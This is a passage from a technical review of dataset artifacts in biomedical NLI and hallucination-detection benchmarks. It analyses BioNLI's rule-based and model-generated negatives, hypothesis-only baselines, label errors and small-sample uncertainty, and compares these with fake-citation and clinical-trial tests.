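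Bastan and colleagues don't report sentence lengths, so it is unclear whether BioNLI has the same problem. In the barley example the difference is reversed, with 45 words in the scientists' conclusion and 14 in the generated sentence. In the yeast example the two are about equally long.

### Removing the traces

One remedy is to delete the items that give the most away. Namjoo and colleagues do this with a procedure called Audit-Prune, which they applied to TruthfulQA, a set of 790 questions about common misconceptions, each with a true and a false answer. Their six-number classifier scored 0.715 on it, mostly because true answers contain more negations. Audit-Prune gives each pair of answers a score:

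*b* = Σ |*β*| · |Δ|

The sum runs over the six features. *β* is the classifier's weight for a feature, and Δ is the difference between the true and the false answer on that feature, in standard deviations. A feature counts only if the difference in the pair has the same direction as in the dataset overall. Suppose true answers generally contain more negations and more words. In one pair, the true answer is 1.5 standard deviations higher on negations but 0.5 lower on words, and the weights are 0.8 and 0.3. The score is 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2, and the difference in length adds nothing because it goes against the general pattern.

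The software removes the pair with the highest score, retrains the classifier and repeats until ROC-AUC is at most 0.53. It then puts back any pair that doesn't push ROC-AUC above 0.53. This left 476 pairs and a ROC-AUC of 0.528. The *judging by the cover* project page reports that the ranking of 14 language models stayed largely the same (a rank correlation of 0.915).

Audit-Prune removed 40% of the data, but it can remove only the cues on its list. Namjoo and colleagues cite a language model that reached 83% on TruthfulQA after training on the answers alone, compared with 69% for their six numbers. Some of that difference may come from knowledge of the facts, but some probably comes from style that the list doesn't cover.

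Builders can also match the style of the false sentences to the true ones while writing them. Xie and colleagues had a language model read batches of genuine chatbot answers and list their stylistic features, such as tone and length. It then merged the lists into guidelines for the model writing the false answers. The guidelines brought the false answers 7% to 12% closer to the genuine ones on measures of text similarity. But trained detectors still found them almost as easily, with an average F1 of 0.908, down from 0.917.

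Each generator also seems to leave its own traces. Xie and colleagues' detectors averaged an F1 of 0.938 on false answers from the model that generated their training data, and 0.846 on those from other models. Training on answers from several models raised the second figure to 0.878.

Editing the premise instead of the hypothesis works better because the same hypothesis then appears with two labels. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* edited the premises of SNLI pairs containing give-away phrases. Every hypothesis with "nobody is" was a contradiction in the original training data, but only half were in the new test set. A hypothesis-only classifier fell from 61.6% accuracy to 49.3% and never got both versions of a pair right, because it saw the same input for both. A classifier that read the premise and hypothesis got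 both versions right 63.5% of the time. Further training on edited pairs raised this to 81.0% and lowered accuracy on ordinary SNLI by only one point.

Better inference may not explain all of that improvement. People wrote the original captions and a language model edited the new ones, so a classifier might learn that "nobody" in the hypothesis means contradiction unless the caption looks edited. It could then predict the label from the caption and hypothesis together, even though neither reveals the label alone.

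A fourth approach changes the classifier and leaves the data alone. Asael, Ziegler and Belinkov (2021), in *A Generative Approach for Mitigating Structural Biases in Natural Language Inference*, split the input into a suspect part *B*, such as the hypothesis, and the rest *R*, and used Bayes' rule to predict the label *y*:

p(*y* | *B*, *R*) = p(*R* | *y*, *B*) · p(*y* | *B*) / Σ p(*R* | *y*′, *B*) · p(*y*′ | *B*)

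The sum runs over all the labels *y*′. The term p(*y* | *B*) is the probability of the label given the hypothesis alone. Setting it to the same value for every label removes the hypothesis-only shortcut by construction. The classifier then has to estimate how probable the premise would be under each label, which is much harder to learn. On SNLI, its accuracy was 70.8%, compared with 90.8% for an ordinary classifier. It was also less accurate on the items that a hypothesis-only classifier gets wrong (73.2% compared with 81.0%), so the ordinary classifier had learned more than the shortcut.

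### What a hypothesis-only failure leaves open

Dataset builders often take a low hypothesis-only score as a sign that a task requires reasoning. *SEA-NLI* reports F1 scores of 21% to 29% for two language models given only its hypotheses, and 77% to 88% when they are given both texts. Its builders conclude that a model has to reason over the pair. But they apparently prompted the models instead of training them on labelled hypotheses, so the models had no chance to learn the dataset's cues. The low scores could mean that the models answered "neutral" most of the time, which is a sensible answer without a premise. Always giving the same answer on three equally common labels produces an average F1 of 17%.

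Even a properly trained hypothesis-only classifier can miss cues that depend on both texts. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) shows this with artificial datasets. One contains three copies of each SNLI hypothesis, one for each label, with the premise replaced by the name of the label. A hypothesis-only classifier can't beat guessing on this dataset, but a model that reads the premise can label every example correctly.

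A classifier that saw only the premises would detect that trick, so they built a version that defeats both tests. They put one code word in the premise and another in the hypothesis, and only the combination gives the label. For example, A with B means entailment, while A with F means contradiction. A classifier that reads both texts needs to memorise only nine combinations.

They also found such a cue in the real SNLI. Their hypothesis-only BERT was 70.1% accurate. Adding just the last noun of the premise raised accuracy to 74.6%, so the extra word solved 15% of the items that had seemed hard. In one of these items, the hypothesis is "The young boy is crying" and the added word is "camera". Those words alone don't imply a contradiction, but people in SNLI's photographs tend to smile at cameras, and the classifier had seen similar training examples.

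Word overlap between premise and hypothesis is the best-known surface cue. Asael and colleagues measured it by masking every word that did not occur in both texts. A classifier trained on the masked text was 56% accurate on MultiNLI, where random guessing is right about a third of the time.

For BioNLI, this matters most for outside entities, where the 0.35 gain from adding the premise could look like evidence of reasoning. Bastan and colleagues tested only with the hypothesis alone and with the full pair. Training an overlap-only classifier, as Asael and colleagues did, could show how much of that gain comes from matching names.

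## How much of the gap comes from rare categories, small samples and wrong labels?

BioLinkBERT caught 56% of the negatives from constrained decoding (GEN-ND) and an average of 92% of those in the five easier rule-based categories. Wrong labels probably account for about six points of that 36-point gap. Rare training examples may account for a little more, but the one experiment on them is hard to interpret. The small test samples make the size of the gap uncertain, but they did not cause it.

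### Rare training examples

Bastan and colleagues say that their four hard categories are the least frequent. GEN-ND accounts for 547 of the 8,508 negatives in the full training set, and GEN, which consists of the model's own mistakes, accounts for 165. Across the nine categories, recall rises with the number of training examples, with a rank correlation of 0.90 for BioLinkBERT.

The most common categories also leave the most cues, though. Every conclusion has two tagged entities, so the software could always swap them, and swaps are easy to spot from the wording alone. Frequency also doesn't explain why swapped numbers are much easier to catch than reversed polarity words, since the training set has only 615 swapped numbers and 711 reversed polarity words.

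Bastan and colleagues also trained on a smaller, more balanced set, with at most 500 negatives in each rule-based category. The cap hardly changed the number of model-generated negatives, but it raised GEN-ND's share of all negatives from 6% to 21% and GEN's from 2% to 6%. The recalls below are for BioLinkBERT.

| Negative | Examples, full training set | Examples, balanced set | Recall after balanced training | Change |
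|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity names swapped | 2,064 | 413 | 0.96 | −0.01 |
| Entity positions swapped | 2,022 | 452 | 0.96 | −0.02 |
| Entity from outside the premise | 1,466 | 335 | 0.97 | −0.02 |
| Verb negated | 837 | 159 | 0.83 | −0.03 |
| Polarity word reversed | 711 | 311 | 0.49 | −0.10 |
| Number swapped | 615 | 256 | 0.82 | +0.01 |
| GEN-ND (constrained decoding) | 547 | 586 | 0.68 | +0.12 |
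| GEN (the model's own mistakes) | 165 | 162 | 0.68 | +0.11 |
| Another entity from the premise | 81 | 80 | 0.67 | +0.17 |

GEN-ND is the largest category of negatives in the balanced set, but recall on it is still 28 points lower than on the swaps. GEN and negated verbs have almost the same number of examples, but recall on them differs by 15 points. The rank correlation between frequency and recall drops to about 0.4, when it should have stayed high if frequency were the main cause of difficulty.

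Reversed polarity words became the hardest category. They lost more than half of their training examples, but that may not explain the drop in recall, because swapped numbers lost about as large a share and recall on them didn't fall.

The balanced set is also a third of the size of the full one (5,544 pairs against 16,997), so 20 passes through it update the weights a third as many times. Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, measured this effect on an encoder that reads a message and picks one of several answers. They trained it on 5% and on 20% of their data, then repeated both runs with as many weight updates as in training on the full data. Accuracy rose by 1.9 points each time, which could easily be chance. Fewer updates are therefore unlikely to explain changes of 10 points or more.

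Random variation between training runs is a bigger worry. With 20% of the data, two of Khan and Misri's runs that differed only in their random seed were 2.3 points apart, even on a test of 1,065 items. Bastan and colleagues report one figure for each classifier and training set, so the variation between runs on a category with 21 or 102 items is unknown.

A cleaner test of rarity would keep the rest of the training set fixed and add GEN-ND negatives in steps. Khan and Misri used nested subsets of their whole dataset, and accuracy rose from 74.3% with 143 examples to 84.8% with 1,413, but only to 86.9% with 2,818. A similar curve for GEN-ND would show whether 547 examples are too few.

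### False alarms after balanced training

The higher recall on rare categories came with more false alarms. BioLinkBERT's F1 on true hypotheses fell from 0.77 to 0.69 after balanced training. By the calculation used earlier for the full training set, it rejected about 31% of true hypotheses, up from 22%. It had become more likely to answer "does not follow" when a hypothesis didn't look like a familiar true conclusion.

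This accounts for most of the improvement on the model-generated negatives. On a test with equal numbers of true hypotheses and GEN-ND negatives, BioLinkBERT's accuracy would be about 67% after training on the full set and 68% after training on the balanced one. The figures for GEN are the same. If the negatives were instead made by reversing polarity words, balanced training would lower its accuracy from 68% to 59%.

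The classifier that saw only the hypotheses improved in much the same way. Its recall on GEN-ND rose from 0.53 to 0.64, but its false-alarm rate also rose, from about 12% to about 29%. With balanced training, adding the abstract to the input raised recall on these sentences by only four points.

Bastan and colleagues' average score on negatives rose from 0.76 to 0.79, although the classifier's overall accuracy fell from about 90% to about 86%. Most of the rise comes from in-text entities, where the gain is two or three more correct answers out of 15.

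These false-alarm rates are averages over all 2,000 true conclusions, and the rate may differ between categories. Only a conclusion with a number in it can produce a swapped number, and only one with a word from the polarity list can produce a reversal. BioLinkBERT's recall of 0.59 on reversed conclusions would show little ability to detect reversals if it also rejected half of the true conclusions that contain a polarity word, but real ability if it rejected only a tenth of them. Bastan and colleagues could settle this without new data by reporting how often the classifier rejects the original conclusions from which each category was made.

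### Small test samples

The test set has 102 GEN-ND negatives, 21 from GEN and 15 in-text entities. A Wilson interval, named after a 1927 paper by Edwin Wilson, gives a range of underlying recalls that fit such a small count. If *p* is the observed recall, *n* the number of items and *z* = 1.96 for a 95% interval, its limits are:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*·√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

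For GEN-ND, *p* = 0.56 and *n* = 102, so the interval is centred at (0.56 + 0.019) / 1.038 = 0.558 and extends 0.095 on either side.

| Negative | Test items | BioLinkBERT's recall | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity names swapped | 2,000 | 0.97 | 0.96 to 0.98 |
| Verb negated | 810 | 0.86 | 0.83 to 0.88 |
| Number swapped | 314 | 0.81 | 0.76 to 0.85 |
| Polarity word reversed | 340 | 0.59 | 0.54 to 0.64 |
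| GEN (the model's own mistakes) | 21 | 0.57 | 0.37 to 0.76 |
| GEN-ND (constrained decoding) | 102 | 0.56 | 0.46 to 0.65 |
| Another entity from the premise | 15 | 0.50 | 0.27 to 0.73 |

The samples are too small to rank the last four rows. Reliably distinguishing a recall of 0.56 from one of 0.59 would take more than 4,000 negatives of each kind. But GEN-ND's upper limit of 0.65 is well below the lower limit for swapped numbers, so sampling error doesn't explain the gap between GEN-ND and the easier rules. GEN alone would be weaker evidence of a gap, because its interval just reaches that of swapped numbers.

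After balanced training, recall on GEN-ND is 0.68, with an interval of 0.58 to 0.76 that overlaps the earlier one. But both classifiers were tested on the same 102 sentences, so it is better to compare them only on the sentences where they disagree. BioLinkBERT got 12 more sentences right after balanced training. If it gained 21 and lost 9, a difference this large would arise by chance about 4% of the time, and if it gained 32 and lost 20, about 13% of the time. Bastan and colleagues publish only the totals, so the actual gains and losses are unknown. On GEN, the improvement is two or three sentences.

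GEN's 0.68 after balanced training is impossible with the stated 21 items, since 14 correct answers would give 0.67 and 15 would give 0.71. The 0.50 for in-text entities is also impossible with the stated 15 items. All eight published recalls for in-text entities are 0.33, 0.50 or 0.67, which would fit a test with 6, 12 or 18 such items. With only 6, the interval around 0.50 would run from 0.19 to 0.81.

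The released data can't resolve this. Stony Brook NLP's *What is BioNLI?*, the dataset's official page, links to downloads of the full and balanced sets, but readers have to write in for the test set. *Me LLaMA* (2024), a paper on medical language models, lists 6,308 test pairs, the number Yang and colleagues started from, while Bastan and colleagues count 9,126.

### Wrong labels

Bastan and colleagues had biomedical graduate students read 25 negatives from each neural method and decide whether the abstract failed to support them. The students judged 84% of the GEN-ND sentences (21 of 25) and 88% of the GEN sentences (22 of 25) to be valid negatives. With so few sentences, the confidence interval for GEN-ND runs from 65% to 94%. The paper also describes this check inconsistently. The main text refers to two experts, the limitations section refers to one, and an appendix gives GEN's validity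 as 90%.

The generated barley sentence that the paper presents as a negative looks mislabeled, because without its entity markers it restates a sentence from the abstract. It omits the experimenters' main point, that the rise in pH is not enough to switch on the gene, but a hypothesis can follow from a premise without stating the premise's main point.

Such labels lower a category's recall by an amount that depends on three quantities:

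observed recall = *v*·*t* + (1 − *v*)·*f*

Here *v* is the label validity, the share of the category's negatives that really don't follow from their premises. *t* is the recall on those valid negatives, which is the figure of interest. *f* is the share of the mislabelled sentences that the classifier rejects. Solving for *t* gives:

*t* = (observed recall − (1 − *v*)·*f*) / *v*

The correction is largest when *f* = 0, meaning that the classifier correctly accepts every mislabelled sentence. With *v* = 0.84, GEN-ND's recall of 0.56 then becomes 0.56 / 0.84 = 0.67, and the 0.68 from balanced training becomes 0.81. These are upper limits for *v* = 0.84. The mislabelled sentences are in fact true hypotheses, so the classifier's false-alarm rate is a more realistic value for *f*. The 0.56 then becomes 0.62 with *f* = 0.22, and the 0.68 becomes 0.75 with *f* = 0.31.

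The uncertainty about *v* matters more than the choice of *f*. Across the interval for *v*, the corrected recall on the full training set would range from 0.58 to 0.74. For GEN-ND to match the recall of 0.92 on the easier rules, about half of its labels would have to be wrong, which the expert check makes very unlikely. Even a perfect classifier would have a measured recall of only about 0.84 on GEN-ND, because it would accept all the mislabelled sentences.

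The unchecked rule-based negatives may have wrong labels too. If the 14% error rate of Naik and colleagues' antonym rule also held for BioNLI's reversed polarity words, the corrected recall on those negatives would be about 0.65 instead of 0.59. High recall on the swaps doesn't mean their labels are right, because a classifier that rejects swapped sentences for their tags or leftover fragments would also reject the ones that are true.

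Wrong training labels can also do harm by teaching a classifier to reject sentences that follow from the abstract. If the expert figures hold for the training set, about 107 of its model-generated negatives are mislabelled. That is 0.6% of the 16,997 training pairs but about one in seven of the model-generated negatives. Khan and Misri deliberately corrupted their training labels. Replacing 10% of them at random made no detectable difference, and replacing 20% at random lowered accuracy by 3.4 points. Replacing 20% lowered it by 7.4 points when the wrong labels were ones that their trained models already tended to confuse with the right ones. BioNLI's errors are closer to this second kind, because they all mark a sentence that follows from the abstract as a negative.

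One experiment tested wrong labels on BioNLI itself, though it didn't train a model on them. In *Benchmarking retrieval-augmented large language models in biomedical NLP*, Li, Zhan and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen2.5-32B labelled examples retrieved from the training set before it answered each question. Its macro-F1 was 91.2 with the original labels, 87.6 when 20% of the labels were wrong and 60.1 when 80% were wrong. Without examples it was 63.2. Both this result and Khan and Misri's suggest that the error rate BioNLI's experts found would lower scores by a few points, far less than the gap between categories.

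### Where label errors tend to be

Recent audits of other datasets find that wrong labels are often more common among negative examples. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) rechecked 1,749 pairs of claims and documents from 14 fact-checking benchmarks. They ran four language models on the pairs and reread the 344 cases in which a model disagreed with the label and three other models judged its reasoning sound. The label was wrong in 117 cases, the model was wrong in 68, and 159 were ambiguous. After they corrected the errors and removed the ambiguous pairs, the "not attributable" class shrank from 869 pairs to 693, while the "attributable" class grew from 872 to 897. The macro-F1 of OpenAI's o1 rose from 72.7 to 85.4, and MiniCheck, a small model trained for the task, fell from second place to fifth.

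The pattern is similar in *SynthAVE* (2026), a dataset of product descriptions with machine-made labels. About 92.6% of all labels were right, but only 79.3% of the labels that marked an item as incorrect were right.

One cause of this bias is that automatic labels often depend on similarity to a single reference text. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) found that such labels tended to mark correct extra details as hallucinations (false or unsupported statements). Removing the extra details reduced the share of correct answers wrongly marked as hallucinations from 52.9% to 23.2%. BioNLI's GEN method has the same weakness because it treats distance from the published conclusion as a sign of falsehood.

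Label errors are also more common among the items that models find hardest. For *RankJudge*, Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026) generated pairs of conversations, planted a flaw in one conversation of each pair, and tested whether 21 language models could find it. An automatic check removed pairs in which the flaw was missing or misplaced, but a human audit found that the remaining label errors were concentrated in the hardest pairs, so Tang and colleagues cut those from the test. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) traces many such errors to labels assigned by the rule used to construct the items, including rules that plant errors. Such a rule marks an answer as worse even when it is the better one.

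As classifiers improve, wrong labels account for a larger share of their apparent errors. In *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026), a study of difficult image benchmarks, the five most accurate models made 42% to 48% of their errors on images flagged as mislabelled. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (Brunello, Curaba and colleagues, 2026) found a related effect in FOLIO, a set of inference problems with translations into formal logic. It corrected 17 of 275 inference labels (6.2%, although the paper gives 8.4%) and found that 42.5% of the translations were wrong. Correcting the translations raised three models' measured translation accuracy by 11 to 23 points, and the strongest model gained the most.

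Some of BioNLI's true hypotheses may also be mislabelled. Bastan and colleagues assumed that a published conclusion follows from the rest of its abstract, but scientists can draw on results that the abstract leaves out. People have made the same mistake when labelling text directly. *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (2025) found errors in 128 of 500 summaries that an earlier dataset had labelled consistent. If 10% of BioNLI's true hypotheses don't follow and BioLinkBERT rejects them all, its real false-alarm rate is about 13% instead of 22%, and it discriminates better than the figures above suggest.

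Some disagreements between experts come from real ambiguity rather than error, especially over hedged conclusions like "may utilize ATP directly". *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) describes how the VariErr NLI dataset separates the two. Four people labelled 500 pairs and wrote a reason for each label. Two months later, the same people judged whether each reason supported its label, without knowing who had written it. A label whose reason doesn't hold up is probably an error, but if two different labels both have good reasons, the pair is ambiguous. Biomedical experts could check every negative in the three rarest categories of BioNLI's test set this way, since there are only 138.

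## Are model-generated negatives harder in other datasets?

Model-generated negatives are harder in some datasets. GPT-5.1, a 2025 language model from OpenAI, missed 34% of the fake citations written by a language model and 15% of those that software made by editing real ones. But in a test on clinical trials, a mechanical change confused one system more than a language model's paraphrases did. The evidence in earlier sections was also mixed. Falsesum's false sentences were harder to spot from their wording than FactCC's rule-based ones, but the hypotheses that language models wrote for SNLI were easier to spot than the crowdworkers'.

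These comparisons are hard to combine because they differ in the source of the false test items, the source of the training items and what the researchers measured.

### Natural, semi-natural and synthetic errors

Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, sort datasets of language-model errors by how the errors arose. Natural errors are those a model made while doing its task. Semi-natural errors also come from a model, but the dataset builders set up the conditions that produced them. Synthetic errors are those the builders constructed.

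BioNLI probably contains synthetic, natural and semi-natural errors. Its seven rules produce synthetic errors. The GEN sentences are natural errors, because the model was meant to write the true conclusion, although the software then kept only some of the failed attempts. The GEN-ND sentences are closer to semi-natural errors, because the constraints pushed the model towards the wrong molecules or roles. The label "model-generated" therefore covers two different kinds of error.

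Belikova and Rykov also treat a score as a property of a detector and a benchmark together. If *d* is the detector and *B* the benchmark, the score is

*S*(*d*; *B*) = average of *μ*(predicted label, correct label) over the items in *B*

where *μ* is the benchmark's measure of success. A different mix of items, a different rule for labelling them or a different *μ* will change *S* even if the detector stays the same. In one of their examples, a single prediction about which words in a text are wrong scores anywhere from 0.27 to 1.00, depending on the unit and the measure. A lower score on a dataset of model-written errors is therefore weak evidence that those errors are harder. Comparisons within one benchmark are more informative.

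### Fake citations

One such comparison comes from Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *HALLMARK*, a test for software that detects made-up references in scientific papers. Each item is a reference with separate fields for title, authors, venue and year. The public development set has 513 real references and 606 false ones, from four sources:

- *Edits:* software changed one part of a real reference, for example by giving a paper another paper's authors.
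- *Language model:* GPT-5.1 wrote nearly all of these, inventing papers, titles for real authors, or identifiers.
- *Templates:* software combined plausible fields at random, or attached invented details to a real identifier.
- *Published papers:* auditors had found these fakes in print.

Three language models then judged each reference. They had no training on the task and could not look anything up.

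| Source of the reference | Number | GPT-5.1 | Qwen3-235B | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Templates | 60 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Published papers | 46 | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| Edits | 410 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Language model | 90 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| Real references flagged as fake | 513 | 0.41 | 0.53 | 0.70 |

The model-written fakes were the hardest for all three models. The gap between these and the edited fakes is 14 to 22 points, which is too large to be chance for GPT-5.1, whose 95% interval on the 90 model-written fakes is 0.55 to 0.75. GPT-5.1 wrote most of the model-written fakes it judged, which might have made them look familiar. But they were also the hardest for the other two models, so that can't be the whole explanation.

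The last row shows how much of this detection comes from models flagging references whether or not they are fake. DeepSeek-V3.2 flagged 72% of the model-written fakes and 70% of the real references, so it could barely tell them apart. On a test with equal numbers of real and fake references, GPT-5.1 would be right about 62% of the time if a language model had written the fakes and 72% if software had edited them.

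Like BioNLI's rule-based negatives, the edited fakes vary in how obvious they are. Some are blatant, such as a paper by "John Doe and Jane Smith" or one dated five years in the future. GPT-5.1 caught every fake with placeholder authors, but only 45% of those with another paper's authors and 58% of those with a slightly altered title. Some of the altered titles differ from the originals only by a hyphen or a British spelling, which many readers wouldn't call fake. With fewer blatant edits, the edited fakes might have looked as hard to catch as the model-written ones.

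The task also has no premise. A model that can't look up a reference has to rely on what it learned in training, so HALLMARK is closer to a hypothesis-only test than to NLI. It supports the idea that model-written falsehoods look more natural, but it can't show that they are harder to check against a text.

Wrong labels were much more common among the model-written fakes than among the edited references. Kim and colleagues had discarded any references GPT-5.1 invented that matched databases of real papers, but a later audit found that 23 of the remaining 113 (20%) were real, compared with 4 of 414 edited references. GPT-5.1 had flagged 10 of those 23 as fake, about the same share as for other real references. With these 23 left in the test, its detection rate on model-written fakes would have been 0.61 instead of 0.66. BioNLI's experts found a similar error rate, 16%, in their small sample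 of GEN-ND negatives.

### Citations that ChatGPT got wrong

HALLMARK uses falsehoods that GPT-5.1 was asked to write, so it also tests references that ChatGPT got wrong without being asked to. Walters and Wilder had asked ChatGPT to write short literature reviews and checked each citation by hand. Kim and colleagues took 341 of these citations, all to journal articles and about half of them false.

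The pattern reverses in this dataset. GPT-5.1 caught 96% of the 139 works that ChatGPT had invented, but only 3 of the 12 real works to which ChatGPT had given the wrong authors. GPT-5.1 also flagged 29% of the correct citations, so it shows no ability to detect wrong authors. Claude Sonnet 4.6 similarly caught 96% of the invented works and 18% of those with wrong authors, but it flagged only 6% of the correct citations.

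Citations of invented works are the most thoroughly model-written items in the set, and they were the easiest to catch. The hard ones differ from a true citation in one field, like an edited reference. Better generators seem to make more of these harder errors. Sonnet 4.6 caught 94% of the false citations from GPT-3.5 but 58% of those from GPT-4, which invented fewer works and more often made errors in citing real ones.

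Oddly, GPT-5.1 caught 96% of ChatGPT's fabrications but 66% of the model-written fakes in the main set. GPT-3.5 probably wrote most of ChatGPT's fabrications, and GPT-5.1 is likely to write more convincing ones. The fields also differ, since the main set covers machine learning and ChatGPT's reviews covered the humanities and the sciences.

### Swapped answers and model errors

*The Semantic Illusion* (Sinha, 2025) shows a larger contrast. It tested a detector of false answers to questions about documents. The detector combines three signals: how similar the answer is to the document, whether an NLI model predicts that the document entails the answer, and how many of the answer's words have a close match in the document. Sinha set the threshold on each dataset so that the detector would catch about 95% of the false answers, then counted how many correct answers it also flagged.

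| Dataset | Source of the false answers | Correct answers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | the answer to a different question | 0% |
| WikiBio | GPT-3's errors in biographies | 50% |
| RAGTruth | errors by several language models | 88% |
| HaluEval | false answers by ChatGPT | 100% |

The swapped answers were trivial to detect. Their average score was 0.49, compared with 0.11 for correct answers, and the two groups didn't overlap. On HaluEval, the averages were 0.33 for false answers and 0.30 for correct ones, so any threshold that flagged most false answers also flagged nearly all the correct ones.

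This isn't good evidence that rules make easier negatives than models do, because each kind of error comes from a different dataset with its own questions and documents. Sinha's swap is also much cruder than BioNLI's. It takes the replacement from a question on a similar topic, so the replacement answers a different question, which is like pairing the barley abstract with a conclusion about another plant. BioNLI's swaps keep every word of the true conclusion, so they would hardly change a similarity score.

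The WikiBio figure also rests on very little data. About 92% of the 238 biographies contain errors, which leaves around 19 correct ones.

The similarity method's failures on model errors reflect its own weaknesses more than the difficulty of the errors. GPT-4o-mini, a small language model that read the document and the answer, caught 67% of HaluEval's false answers while flagging 7% of the correct ones. To catch the same share of false answers, the similarity method would have had to flag about 78% of the correct ones. As described earlier, Namjoo and colleagues separated HaluEval's false answers from the correct ones almost perfectly using only six numbers, such as length and word variety.

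### Altered statements about clinical trials

Of these tests, the most similar to BioNLI is a 2024 competition on clinical trials, which Jullien, Valentino and Freitas (2024) describe in *SemEval-2024 Task 2*. The premises come from 1,000 public reports on breast cancer trials. Experts wrote 2,400 statements that the reports either support or contradict, such as one giving the length of a treatment protocol as 14 days. The organisers then altered the statements in the development and test sets.

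| Change | Altered statement | Label | Made by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | the treatment plan has a duration of 14 days | stays | ChatGPT |
| Different units | the protocol lasts 2 weeks | stays | ChatGPT |
| Added definition | a definition of "lacks energy", then the original | stays | copied from a medical thesaurus |
| Contradiction | the protocol spans an entire year | flips | ChatGPT |
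| Different number | the protocol lasts 3 hours | flips | ChatGPT |

People corrected ChatGPT's mistakes and discarded poor versions. This left 5,000 altered test statements, including 1,500 contradictions and 276 with a contradictory number. The organisers didn't alter the training set, so that systems wouldn't learn the patterns of the changes.

They measured two things. Let *f* be 1 if a system answers "entailment" and 0 if it answers "contradiction", and let *yᵢ* be an original statement and *xᵢ* its altered version. Then:

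faithfulness = (1/*N*) Σ |*f*(*yᵢ*) − *f*(*xᵢ*)|

consistency = (1/*N*) Σ (1 − |*f*(*yᵢ*) − *f*(*xᵢ*)|)

Faithfulness is the share of label-flipping changes for which the system changed its answer. It counts only cases where the system judged the original correctly. Consistency is the share of changes that keep the label for which the answer stayed the same. A system that rejected statements whenever the wording looked unfamiliar would do well on faithfulness and badly on consistency, so consistency serves the same purpose as the false-alarm rate in BioNLI.

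These are some of the results, with consistency turned around so that both of the last two columns show how often the system changed its answer:

| System | F1 on original statements | Changed answer when the label flipped | Changed answer when the label stayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, best entry, prompted only | 0.78 | 95% | 22% |
| DeBERTa, average of five entries | 0.76 | 76% | 25% |
| BioLinkBERT-large | 0.72 | 59% | 36% |
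| SciFive | 0.70 | 28% | 48% |
| BERT-base | 0.62 | 44% | 46% |

GPT-4 and DeBERTa, a fine-tuned encoder, do equally well on the original statements but differ by 19 points on the altered ones. BioLinkBERT-large, a bigger version of one of BioNLI's two encoders, detected 59% of the flipped labels, close to the smaller version's 56% recall on GEN-ND negatives. But it also changed its prediction on more than a third of the rewrites that kept the label. BERT-base changed its prediction about as often whether or not the label had flipped.

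None of the competition's contradictions comes from a fixed rule, so it doesn't allow a direct comparison of the two ways of making negatives. It does allow a comparison of loose rewriting with a narrow edit, because the prompt for numbers told ChatGPT to change nothing except numbers and units. *FZI-WIM at SemEval-2024 Task 2* (2024) describes one of the two best systems by F1. When the system gave only a label, it changed its answer on 80% of the rewritten contradictions and 85% of the altered numbers. When it reasoned step by step first, the figures were 89% and 92%. Rewritten contradictions were slightly harder both times, but there were only 114 altered numbers, so the difference could be chance. In BioNLI the corresponding gap, between GEN-ND and swapped numbers, is 25 points.

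Some of the altered numbers may also have been too easy. In the organisers' example for ChatGPT, a 5% reduction in the share of cells with a certain marker becomes a 105% reduction, which is impossible, so a reader could reject it without opening the trial report.

Adding a definition, the one mechanical change, caused the most trouble. The same system kept its answer on 78% to 80% of the paraphrases but only 57% to 66% of the statements with a definition attached, and reasoning step by step made this worse. However, *SEME at SemEval-2024 Task 2* (2024) reports that one encoder, a RoBERTa already trained on NLI, was stable across both kinds of change.

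The disagreement may partly be about labels. The organisers treat the definitions as universally true, so adding one to a statement shouldn't change its label. But a trial report doesn't define "lacks energy", so a strict judge might say the combined statement doesn't follow from the report. BioNLI's labelling convention pushes classifiers towards the same strictness.

### Training data that resembles the test

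In the tests so far, most of the models had trained little or not at all on the kind of negatives they were given. BioNLI, however, used the same rules and the same language model to generate the negatives in its training and test sets, so the classifiers could learn the patterns typical of each method.

Goyal and Durrett showed in 2021 how much this can matter. Besides the rule-based edits of news summaries described earlier, they trained classifiers on paraphrases from a language model. The model produced several versions of each true summary, ranked by probability, and they used the tenth because they expected low-ranked versions to be more likely to contain mistakes. They labelled any new information in it as an error. Each range below covers three classifiers, and guessing would score 50%.

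| Training data | Accuracy on new data of the same kind (%) | Real errors, CNN and Daily Mail (%) | Real errors, BBC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based edits | 94–96 | 72–77 | 51–54 |
| Tenth-best paraphrases | 91–98 | 64–72 | 52–54 |
| 2,000 human-labelled BBC summaries | – | 56 at best | 66–79 |

Models learned both kinds of artificial data easily, but this prepared them poorly for real errors. The paraphrases came from a neural model, as the real errors did, but they were no better than the other kind as training data and slightly worse on the CNN and Daily Mail summaries. One likely reason is that a paraphraser rewords one sentence while a summariser compresses and combines many, so they make different errors.

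On BBC summaries, classifiers trained on 2,000 human-labelled examples did far better than those trained on 40,000 or more artificial examples. A classifier that learned which words in each summary were wrong scored 78.7%, compared with 65.6% when the same data had only one label per summary. Classifiers trained on the human-labelled data did poorly on CNN and Daily Mail summaries, where the best scored 55.9%.

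It didn't matter much which summariser had made the errors in the training data. For each of four summarisers, Goyal and Durrett trained one classifier on errors that included that summariser's own and another on errors from the others only. The two classifiers scored within three points of each other, and neither was consistently better. All the summarisers had learned from the same BBC data, which was apparently enough to make their errors alike.

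*Recipe-Matching, Not Equivalence* (Habibullah, Alshiekh and colleagues, 2026) reports a more controlled experiment in a different field, the search for mathematical problems. The task is to find a reworded version of a given problem among 117,088 documents. A language model, Gemini-3-flash, wrote the reworded versions using a fixed prompt. It also wrote the benchmark's adversarial negatives, called "near-misses", by making small edits that turn the problem into a different one.

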